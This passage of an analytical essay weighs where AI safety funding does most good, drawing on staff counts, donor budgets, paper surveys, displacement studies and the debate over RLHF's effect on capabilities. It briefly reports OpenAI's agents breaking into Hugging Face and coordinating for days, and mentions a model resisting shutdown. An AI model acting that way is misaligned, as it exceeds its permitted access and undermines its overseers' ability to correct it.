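The study's first version left out some relevant papers because of errors in the team's code, and the team published a correction in September 2024. Readers found more gaps in the corrected version. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the study, Arthur Conmy estimated that the study had missed about half of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability work. He listed three missing papers, two more that would count under a broad definition, and some blog posts he thought were as good as updates the study had counted for Anthropic.

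Delaney replied that neither of the team's searches had found most of these papers, and that adding them by hand would treat the companies inconsistently. For the blog posts, the team had let each company decide what to call a paper. This rule was easy to apply but favoured companies that use the word broadly.

Adding Conmy's five papers would hardly change the overall picture, raising interpretability from 24% to 28% of the total. The counts for small categories are much less reliable. One more paper on model organisms would have doubled that area's count, and the searches clearly missed more than one paper elsewhere. We can safely conclude that companies published far more on human feedback than on model organisms, but the ratio of thirty-one to one is unreliable.

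Stein-Perlman noted that counting papers also ignores how good they are. Ryan Greenblatt, who had led the main paper on control, thought that research outside the companies had probably contributed more to safety in total than research inside them. If he was right, a donor has to look well beyond three companies to judge whether an area is neglected. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) later combined the study's data on Anthropic and OpenAI with other records to cover 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities.

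Critch expected that multi-agent reinforcement learning would not be neglected at all by 2030, while Delaney and colleagues expected companies to go on avoiding multi-agent safety. Both forecasts can be right if companies pay to make AI systems work together and leave the resulting dangers to someone else. Critch was scoring research on how to train groups of AI systems, which companies want because they hope to deploy fleets of them. He gave it only 2 for helpfulness because he thought those fleets might endanger people.

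The two do agree about agent foundations, which Delaney and colleagues counted as part of safety by design. Companies had little reason to fund it in either 2020 or 2024. By 2024, however, MIRI had moved away from the subject because it had become "increasingly pessimistic" that the work would produce significant results in time. A donor who funds agent foundations is unlikely to duplicate a company's work, but has to explain why MIRI, the group that knew the subject best, gave up on it.

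## Who does safety research now, and were the forecasts right?

By September 2025 about 620 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, roughly twice as many as in 2022. Nearly 500 more worked on governance, policy and advocacy. The technical figure adds up estimates for about 70 organisations, based mostly on their websites. Sorted by employer, it comes out roughly like this:

| Employer | Technical safety staff, September 2025 |
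|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI | 90 |
| Smaller companies | 70 |
| Universities | 130 |
| Governments | 50 |
| Non-profits | 280 |

Nearly all the government staff work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before companies release them and funds outside research.

These numbers are rough. The list includes the non-profit Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It shows 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, though one of the center's researchers put the figure at 18. It also omits many Chinese groups and any professor who works on safety but doesn't call their lab a safety lab.

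The company figure is the least certain. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) gives a rough count of 373 full-time safety staff at four companies, or 3.4% of a workforce of more than 11,000. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where the 2025 list has 15.

OpenAI is unlikely to have hired 185 safety researchers in six months. The 2025 list covers only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and its compiler partly inferred their size from what each company publishes. Olson counted safety-oriented jobs more broadly. Replacing the 90 with her 373 raises the estimate for the whole field to about 900 people and, assuming logarithmic returns, makes an extra researcher worth about a third less. For a donor who cares only about extreme risks, the smaller figure is probably closer to the right one.

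Companies don't publish their safety budgets, so staff numbers are the easiest way to compare safety with their other work. Olson's 3.4% is consistent with Arb Research's figure of less than 5%. Safety's share of spending is probably lower still, because computing is a large part of an AI company's budget and most of it goes to training and running products. Olson likened the investment in safety roles to a rounding error next to the money spent on making AI more powerful.

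Lists of organisations are a poor guide to universities, where papers tell us more. The three main machine learning conferences accepted 9 papers on AI safety in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of the three still to come this year. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. (A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so there is some error at the edges.)

Most of that growth came from people with no known tie to the safety field. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers were tied to a recognised safety organisation, AI company or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with full text available were. The search probably missed about a tenth of such ties, but that hardly changes the result. This growth is the best evidence so far that academics will work on safety without a donor prompting them, although some of these papers are only loosely related to serious risks.

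### Where the money comes from

Donations have grown much faster than staff. Coefficient Giving committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351m in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352m, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The main donors' figures, in millions of dollars, are:

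| Donor | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Smaller funds | 19 | 30 |
| Total | 505 | 1,780 |

Several of the 2026 figures are guesses. Longview's, for instance, is double what it moved in the first half of the year. Some money is also counted twice because one fund gave it to another.

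If importance and tractability stay the same, a 3.5-fold rise in funding divides the value of an extra dollar by 3.5. By Farquhar's figures, that value fell by a factor of 3.7 between 2014 and 2016, so donors now face almost as large a drop in a single year.

The real drop is probably smaller, because Farquhar counted spending, while most of the 2026 figures are promises. Donors promise money faster than grantees can spend it. Coefficient Giving's $68m grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three years. The funder's largest AI safety grant, $160m, went to Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research, but $52m of that depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs.

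People are now scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments will have grown sixfold in two years, while the number of technical researchers took three years to double. It reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and the main limit on its own grantmaking is staff time. It encourages grantees to budget for higher salaries and more computing. The field therefore looks much more crowded to a donor who measures crowdedness by spending than to one who counts researchers. I think counting researchers is more accurate as long as organisations can't hire fast enough to use the money they have.

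The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, has made large pledges that only partly concern AI safety. OpenAI has said that the foundation will invest at least $1 billion over the next year, but this covers medicine, jobs and community programmes as well as "AI resilience". The foundation has also promised $25 billion over a longer period to AI resilience and curing diseases. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba announced that the resilience programme was finalising more than $130m in grants. The programme covers defences against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. If these four areas got equal shares, model safety would receive about $33m.

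Governments spend far less than the large donors on grants for alignment research. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched a research fund of just over £15m (*Announcing the Alignment Project*). By February 2026 the fund had £27m and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in 8 countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about $36m, the same amount Coefficient Giving gave the non-profit Redwood Research in a single grant in November 2025.

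Some of the £27m is private money. OpenAI gave £5.6m, and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and two British research agencies. Adding up government, company and charity budgets separately could easily count the same money twice. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* also mentions venture capital for "commercial alignment solutions", so some backers evidently expect parts of alignment to be profitable.

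Companies sometimes pay for research they don't control. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it contributed because no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and because it wants to support ideas from outside the big laboratories. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service. These sums are small, but donors can no longer assume that companies fund only their own teams.

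AISI is the strongest example of a government doing the work itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with attracting excellent technical staff to government for less than companies pay. But it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so its testing depends on the companies' goodwill. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in an interview in Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) that government institutes had found it hard to keep staff.

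Berger also said that groups like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an obvious interest in believing this, but events in July give his claim some support. OpenAI had about 200 safety staff, but when its agents broke into Hugging Face, it still brought in Redwood, which donors had built, as one of two outside groups to analyse what had happened.

### What companies study and what they leave out

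Strauss and colleagues' dataset shows what the researchers work on. It contains 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The papers come from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). Strauss and colleagues used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories.

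When a paper had authors from several places, each institution got credit in proportion to its number of authors. On that basis the two groups compare as follows:

| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Citations | 119,845 | 78,858 |
| Citations per paper | 78 | 22 |
| Share of papers on safety and reliability | 16% | 12% |

Google DeepMind had more citations than the top four universities combined. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each far ahead of every university in the sample.

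The comparison shows that a few companies have a great deal of influence over which safety problems other researchers take up. It doesn't show that companies do more safety research than universities overall, because it includes most of the leading Western AI companies but only a small part of academia. It also relies on citations, which measure attention, and a paper about a famous model attracts a lot of attention.

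The companies' safety research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release. They have largely left ethics and bias to academics. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks that appear once people are using a product:

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and other errors | 24 | 28 |
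| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 |
| Advertising, hiring and other commercial uses | 5 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

Together, these subjects make up about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots, although families were already suing Character.ai, a chatbot company, over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

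The companies publish nearly as many papers on errors as the universities do, but fewer than half as many overall. This fits their incentives, since a company loses customers when its chatbot invents facts, while misinformation mostly harms people who never bought the product.

A keyword search misses any paper that uses different words. Companies also study their products privately, and they have a reason not to publish some of the results, since a study of how a chatbot manipulates its users would help anyone who wanted to sue. The low counts are therefore weaker evidence that companies haven't done the research than that the public doesn't know about it.

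A grant might not achieve much here, because outside researchers can't see the conversation logs and incident reports they would need. That is partly why so few people work in the field. Strauss and colleagues want companies to open some of this data to approved researchers, with legal protection for both sides. Until that happens, a donor may achieve more by paying people to negotiate access than by funding another study without it.

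Strauss and colleagues blame the gap partly on profit and partly on what they call "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with risks to human survival. But a donor who shares that preoccupation will conclude from the companies' focus on alignment that one of the problems she cares about most is less neglected than it was.

Shares of published work are a poor measure of a company's priorities. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke classified 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. But readers pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate site that Finke hadn't searched, and that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. A company could therefore double its capabilities research without changing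 its published safety share.

### How the forecasts have done

Critch made his forecasts for 2030, so some of them still have time to come true or fail. Delaney and colleagues made theirs in 2024. The conference papers since 2019 and Strauss and colleagues' data give a rough score:

| Forecast | From | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Preference learning will stop being neglected | Critch | Right |
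| Interpretability will lose most of its neglect | Critch | Right on volume, and early |
| Companies will take up fairness | Critch | Wrong so far |
| Agent foundations will stay neglected | Critch | Right |
| Companies will neglect multi-agent safety | Delaney and colleagues | Probably right |
| Companies will neglect safety by design | Delaney and colleagues | Probably right, but donors have stepped in |
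| Companies will neglect model organisms | Delaney and colleagues | Unclear |
| Companies will take up control if outsiders show it works | Delaney and colleagues | Too early to say |

The forecasts were most clearly right about interpretability. It is now the largest safety subject at the conferences, with 657 of 2,328 papers, followed by alignment training, which includes preference learning, with 457. In 2020, Critch had seen no company advertising for transparency engineers. By 2025, Goodfire, founded in 2024, had about 29 people working on interpretability, almost as many as are listed for all of Google DeepMind's technical safety work.

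Critch's scores were about progress, though, which a count of papers can't measure. Dan, the radiology commenter, believed that most work on explaining AI decisions added little real understanding. If the same is true of most of these papers, interpretability could be crowded and still neglected in Critch's sense.

Critch's forecast for fairness has held up badly. He expected commercial incentives to drive research on both transparency and fairness, but they have strongly driven only transparency research. This is probably because understanding a model helps a company improve it, while treating people fairly mostly helps people who can't tell when they've been treated unfairly. A rejected job applicant, for example, rarely learns that an AI system marked her down. Critch's reasoning from incentives worked well for problems that customers could see.

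Delaney and colleagues seem to have been right about multi-agent safety, which accounts for only 45 of the conference papers. The Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated for several days, may change this, though perhaps only partly. All the agents belonged to OpenAI, so everyone knew whom to blame. The company now has a strong reason to study how its own agents behave in groups, but much less reason to study how they interact with another company's agents, which was the case Delaney and colleagues worried about most.

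The result for model organisms is unclear because conference papers are a poor measure of the research. Conferences accepted only five papers on the subject in eight years, but companies publish much of their work as reports and blog posts. Paper counts are a poor measure of control research too. Conferences have accepted only nine papers on it, yet Redwood, which pioneered the subject, is getting more than $70m from Coefficient Giving over two years. OpenAI asked Redwood for help, which shows that a company valued the group's skills, but not that companies have begun doing control research themselves.

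Safety by design shows that a forecast of what companies will do isn't enough to tell donors what will be neglected. The closest work to it, mathematical and theoretical research on alignment, now has Resolution's $160m, about 24 times what Farquhar estimated the entire field spent in 2016. Coefficient Giving also gave $10m to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A donor who used the 2024 list as a guide in 2026 would be right that companies had left a gap, but would find that another donor had already put money into it.

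In 2016, Karnofsky worried that companies and academics might end up pursuing every relevant angle. That clearly hasn't happened, since agent foundations has just 27 of the conference papers. A trend line drawn in 2022 predicted 484 technical safety researchers by 2025. The actual count was 620, though some of the difference may come from a more thorough search for organisations.

### New duties for companies

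Until recently, the forecasts could treat a company's legal duties as fixed, but governments are now changing those duties. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

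The deadlines carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments from September that remain voluntary. *What's In A Name?*, published in November by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. A promise to form a safety team changes little at a company that already has 200 people in safety jobs, but it could matter more at xAI, which had two or three by Olson's count.

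State laws are binding. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York will do the same from January 2027 and require them to report serious incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, November 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

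These rules require documents, reports and audits rather than research. They will still affect what companies fund, because an auditor needs tests and a company needs to pass them. Take a grant for a test that measures whether a model deceives its users, in the model from the second section, with V at 100, E at 10 and D at zero. If there was a 30% chance that others would build an equally good test in time, the grant was worth

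0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73.

If the audit laws raise that chance to 80%, it is worth 28. A donor who funded routine tests in 2024 should therefore check whether auditing firms are about to sell the same tests.

The laws do much less to encourage research that no auditor will ask about. A company can describe in its framework how it would respond if its model resisted shutdown, even if no one has worked out how to prevent that resistance. If legal deadlines pull a company's safety staff towards paperwork and testing, basic research could become more neglected.

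### When donations reduce the value of donations

The other big change is how much money AI itself may produce for charity. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. Berger told Smith that if the owners gave away a tenth of those assets each year, donations would rise by roughly $40 billion a year. Fortune (2026) put all charitable giving in the United States at $617.2 billion in 2025, so the new money would add about 6%.

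Anthropic filed to go public in October. Fortune reported that month, in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, that the company's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. Staff at AI companies already give to other causes, such as farm animal welfare, and pledges can take decades to become grants.

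Even a small share of the $40 billion would be large for this field. If safety got 5% of it, or $2 billion a year, on top of the $1.8 billion that donors expect to commit in 2026, funding would rise to $3.8 billion. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar would then do only 47% as much good as it does now (1.8 ÷ 3.8). If safety got 10% of the new money, an extra dollar would do 31% as much. The new donations alone would cause this drop, even if no company or university changed its plans.

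The prospect of this money affects the value of a grant today. Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan, and groups that grow today will be able to use the later money well. This is the compounding case from Cotton-Barratt's second model. If only total spending by the deadline matters, a dollar given before the listings has no advantage over one given after them. The compounding case is most convincing for grants that train researchers or start organisations, and least convincing for a one-off study that somebody could commission just as easily in 2028.

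The money may also never arrive. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on the value of those companies. If their share prices collapsed, safety groups could lose their funding just after expanding to spend it. In the example, a dollar would then do about twice as much good as it would if the extra $2 billion had arrived. A donor whose wealth doesn't depend on AI companies could do the most good by saving some money for such a year.

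## Does outside money replace other research or lead to more of it?

In theory, a grant could displace other money or attract more of it. Economists have looked for evidence of which happens in practice since the 1950s, and some of the best comes from American medical research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scores grant applications and funds the best-rated first until the money runs out. Applicants just above the cut-off are usually much like those just below it, so comparing the two groups comes close to an experiment.

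Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, used the funding cut-off to study applications for the NIH's standard research grants from 1980 to 2000. They found that a grant of about $1.7m led to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. An applicant would therefore have published about 14 papers in that time without the grant.

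Jacob and Lefgren's explanation is that scientists who lose one grant find money elsewhere. If so, a single funder has little effect on how much a good scientist publishes, but it may still have a large effect on the total amount of research. If a charity gives $1.7m to a scientist the NIH rejected, it has that much less for everyone else, and another scientist may go without. Jacob and Lefgren's comparison follows only NIH applicants, so it can't detect a loss to somebody who never applied.

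This finding probably fits AI safety better now than it did in 2015. An academic whom the Future of Life Institute turned down that year had few other places to ask for safety money. She would have kept publishing, but probably on another subject, so a grant could change what she studied even if it didn't change how much she wrote. Donors now expect to commit about $1.8 billion in a year, so a strong applicant whom one donor rejects has a good chance with the next. A donor therefore has more influence over people whom other funders would overlook than over strong applicants.

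### How companies respond to public research

In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues used the same cut-offs to study how drug and biotechnology companies respond when the government pays for more research in their area. The NIH has 27 institutes and centres, most devoted to a disease or a part of the body. About 180 committees, each covering a scientific topic, score the applications, and each institute then funds the applications assigned to it in order of score.

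Luck affects which applications near the cut-off get funded. Suppose ten applications on the genetics of diabetes fall close to the line. On average, we would expect the institute to fund five. If it funds seven, the subject gets a windfall of two grants that has little to do with how promising it is. Azoulay and colleagues added up such windfalls across research areas and compared them with the patents that companies later obtained.

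An extra $10m of NIH money led to 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. This estimate allows for displacement by including all company patents in the areas that the money could have affected, even those that didn't build on NIH work. Because the total rose, the money led to more company patents than it displaced. Companies may not have spent more on research, though, since public research could also have helped them get more patents out of the same budget.

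Half of the new patents were for diseases other than the one the NIH grant was meant for. Azoulay and colleagues could find these patents only because they traced citations from patents to papers and from papers to grants, instead of searching within each grant's intended disease area.

Drug companies build on public research because they can sell the resulting drugs. An AI company has a similar reason to build on research that makes its chatbot more useful, but much less reason to build on research whose benefits go to outsiders. Even if a company does build on safety research, a donor can't assume the new work will be about safety. Hardly anyone would regret a cancer grant that ended up helping people with diabetes, but a safety donor might regret a grant that led to a more capable model.

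### Thirty-three findings

The evidence from other industries is more mixed. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 35 years of research on whether government money for research and development (R&D) displaces companies' own spending. They sorted 33 findings by the level at which economists had looked:

| Level | Findings of net displacement | All findings |
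|---|---|---|
| Firms, or parts of firms | 9 | 19 |
| Industries and countries | 2 | 14 |
| Total | 11 | 33 |

They warned against simply counting the results, because the methods and subsidies varied so much. But the gap between the two levels is informative. When a field of science is promising, governments and companies both fund it, which can look like crowding in even if neither affects the other. This is a bigger problem in studies that compare whole industries.

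Another reason for the gap is that public money can raise researchers' pay. Austan Goolsbee found that American scientists and engineers earned more when the government spent more on R&D. Suppose an AI company employs 100 safety researchers at $300,000 each, and donors' money then pushes salaries up by 10%. Three researchers leave, but the company's salary bill still rises from $30m to $32m. A study of budgets would find $2m of crowding in, although the company now does less safety research.

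AI safety is vulnerable to this effect because it is short of people, and Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to budget for higher salaries. If a non-profit uses its grant to hire someone from a university's safety lab, the grant displaces research at the university even if no other funder spends less. The grant adds to the field only if the university finds a replacement or the researcher does better work in the new job.

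The review's figures still count against the claim that safety research with commercial value has roughly zero counterfactual impact. If that were true, each outside dollar would displace nearly a dollar of companies' own spending on the same work. Frank Lichtenberg's industry study, one of the two that found displacement at the higher level, estimated that each dollar displaced eight cents. Richard Levin and Peter Reiss found that an extra public dollar led companies to spend between 7 and 74 cents more.

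Most of these studies, though, looked at government contracts with companies, often for military or space technology that the government wanted to buy. A donor who pays a university to publish safety research is in a different position. The closest match in the review is Andrew Toole's study of the drug industry, which found that a 1% increase in the stock of public basic research raised companies' R&D spending by about half a per cent after six to eight years. A donor who hopes that basic safety research will lead companies to spend more on R&D may therefore have to wait until the 2030s for much of the increase.

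Ending a subsidy may also reduce companies' own research spending by more than starting one raises it. Edwin Mansfield and Lorne Switzer asked 25 companies how they would respond to changes in government money for energy research. The companies said they would add 6 cents of their own over two years for each extra public dollar, but cut 25 cents over two years and another 19 in the third for each dollar withdrawn. If AI companies behave the same way, a donor who plans to leave a field after a year or two should be wary of making the field depend on the donor's money.

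### When two teams find the same thing

Grants can also displace research when two teams unknowingly work on the same problem. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how often teams do this in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists must upload their results to a shared database before publishing, and the database keeps the results hidden for a few months. Hill and Stein could therefore see when one team had finished before a rival's result became public.

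They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. If the winning team in one of these races had not received a grant, another team would probably have solved the same protein structure within months.

That 5% is a minimum for how often someone else would have made the discovery. It leaves out teams that gave up early because a rival had published, and teams that would have started a year later. Once a result is public, few people try to find it again, so nobody can observe how much later it would otherwise have been discovered.

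The losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner, a smaller loss than the 59% that surveyed scientists expected. Teams that lost at an earlier stage often changed their plans. They took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams scooped at the last moment, and they tended to add more structures and write more about what the protein does. Some of the effort that a rival's grant displaced therefore went into related work that the rival hadn't done.

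AI safety has fewer questions with one right answer, so exact duplicate studies are probably rarer. Two groups studying whether models deceive their users will usually build different tests and may reach different conclusions. Near-duplicates may still be common, because many people in the field know one another, read the same research agendas and use the same few models.

### Researchers who moved into industry

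In AI safety, outside money has led to more research largely by supporting researchers whom other organisations later hired. Farquhar noted for AI Impacts that researchers had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI. They came from MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, which all relied heavily on donations. Donors therefore helped produce the handful of safety researchers that industry had in 2016. Farquhar also expected the Future of Life Institute's grants to train people whom larger research centres could hire once the grants ran out.

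When a researcher moves from a non-profit to a company, the field gains a researcher only if the non-profit trains a replacement. But the move can make that person more useful, since companies have the best models and the most computing power. Farquhar thought it conceivable that a researcher at DeepMind was ten times as valuable as the same researcher elsewhere, which would justify the roughly tenfold rise in cost he assumed for such a move.

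Paul Christiano, for example, was still a doctoral student when he won his Future of Life Institute grant. According to a podcast interview with him (Filan, 2021), he finished his doctorate in 2017, then researched alignment at OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team. He was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute. He might have followed much the same path without the grant, but anyone who measured industry's contribution by listing OpenAI's safety staff would include him and overlook the donors who had supported him and his colleagues.

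### Would RLHF have appeared anyway?

Christiano was also the first author of the 2017 RLHF paper, in which he and his co-authors at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and agents that play video games. OpenAI's researchers later applied the method, which safety researchers had developed, to language models. In November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, which used RLHF to turn a model that predicts text into a helpful assistant and became the most successful AI product yet.

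In early 2023 Christiano defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and a critic argued with him in the comments. The critic thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. The critic also thought ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, mainly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft.

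Christiano thought someone else would probably have developed RLHF. He believed that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have turned to language models and tried RLHF or something equally good. If companies had done without RLHF, Christiano thought the most likely reason was that a cruder method worked just as well, such as supervised training, in which a model learns to copy examples of good conversations.

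The critic answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial AI. An RLHF team at a company with no ties to Christiano's circle would be better evidence. The critic knew of no capabilities-focused laboratory that had an RLHF team before ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded or joined.

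A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, threatened users. The critic, relying on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen, thought Microsoft had used supervised training instead of RLHF and ended up with a product it couldn't sell. If so, Christiano had underestimated how much RLHF mattered commercially. But it would also be more likely that others would have developed RLHF anyway, because a company with an unsellable chatbot has a strong reason to look for a better method.

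RLHF would probably have appeared without safety researchers, though perhaps some years later. The method was useful to anyone who wanted to sell a chatbot. But five years after the 2017 paper described it, the critic could find no independent team using it on a serious product, which suggests that companies can overlook a profitable idea for years after it is published.

### How much did it speed up capabilities?

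The two then tried to agree on numbers. The critic guessed that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023. Another commenter thought these figures were too high, but if they were right, an extra $10 billion would be a 2% to 5% increase, which Christiano would probably accept. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic put the delay at 8 to 16 weeks, partly because money that ChatGPT attracted was more likely to go into building AGI than the average AI investment.

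The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which makes RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought supervised training would have had a very similar effect, so his estimate for RLHF alone would be well under four weeks. He expected the public to find out soon anyway how capable language models were, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. An estimate in weeks also leaves out some of the harm. The critic worried even more that ChatGPT had drawn large companies into the race, which might make regulation harder.

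People often use "it would have happened anyway" to defend RLHF, but the argument applies to its benefits as well as its harms. Suppose safety researchers brought RLHF forward by t years. Each extra year of having it did b of good, by giving developers more control over their models, and h of harm, by speeding up the race. The net effect was

t × (b − h).

If others were about to develop RLHF, t was small, so the early work did little harm but also little good. Lowering t can't turn a harmful result into a beneficial one. A researcher who excuses the harm because others would have caused it must give up the same share of the credit. The critic had noticed this tension in earlier arguments, when people working on RLHF said it probably wouldn't happen without them.

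A criticism Christiano found more compelling is that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop basic RLHF and studied something else in the meantime, because most of the research meant to follow it didn't work well on models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected techniques such as debate to start producing interesting results on much smaller models, but underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about a hundred.

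### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

Three months before the RLHF paper, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30m, to be paid over three years. According to *OpenAI — General Support* (Open Philanthropy, 2017), OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy offered general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything, and a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

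Displacement helps explain why a donor might prefer this arrangement. A grant restricted to safety could have freed OpenAI's own safety budget for capabilities, so the restriction might have added little to safety spending. A director, however, can try to change how the organisation spends all its money. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, and Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and encourage alignment research where it looked promising. If his influence moved 1% of $3 billion in later spending to safety, the shift would be as large as the grant.

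Open Philanthropy also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. This was why it gave OpenAI so much more. It gave MIRI $3.75m over three years that October (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*), an eighth of what it gave OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that its technical advisers Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. A few days after the grant was announced, Sarah Constantin said that it looked like nepotism from the outside. She accepted that people find opportunities through friends, but wanted an impersonal test before the money was given. A donor who gives to gain influence has trouble providing such a test, because the donor exerts most of that influence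 in private.

Later judgments of the grant face the same difficulty. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an online discussion, an anonymous commenter said Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but thought it was hard to tell what difference this had made. The same commenter recalled that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had been relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy joined. If so, OpenAI would have survived without the grant. Another commenter replied that this was the wrong comparison, because without the $30m OpenAI might have had less money or had to accept worse terms from somebody else.

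In July 2023, OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured for alignment research over the next four years. One supporter took this as a sign that the grant had worked. A sceptic pointed out that the computing power used for training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have 311 times as much after four years, and the promised amount would be 0.06% of the total. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible within a year of the promise.

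The board seat also gave less control than it seemed to. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, by then chief executive, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Asked about the grant in a podcast interview before the firing, Karnofsky said that faster AI progress was bad, all else being equal, but that OpenAI had also set some important precedents. He thought OpenAI probably cared more about the risks than a company in its place would have.

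### Did safety money make the race worse?

In April 2017, Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that people who feared superintelligent AI had given money to reduce the danger but had funded what was most likely to increase it. He was criticizing Musk's support for OpenAI as well as Open Philanthropy's grant.

Hoffman argued that if OpenAI's research was relevant to building superintelligence, OpenAI would create a race. DeepMind had been far enough ahead to slow down and check its work when something looked dangerous, but with a close rival it might cut corners. OpenAI also published its results, which could help less careful groups catch up. If the research wasn't relevant, which Hoffman thought more likely, OpenAI would draw money, talent and attention away from groups such as MIRI that worked directly on the problem.

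Several people replied that he had exaggerated DeepMind's lead. Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had large AI research groups before OpenAI existed. Andrew Schreiber thought DeepMind itself had done far more to start a race when its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, because Go matters so much in China, Japan and Korea.

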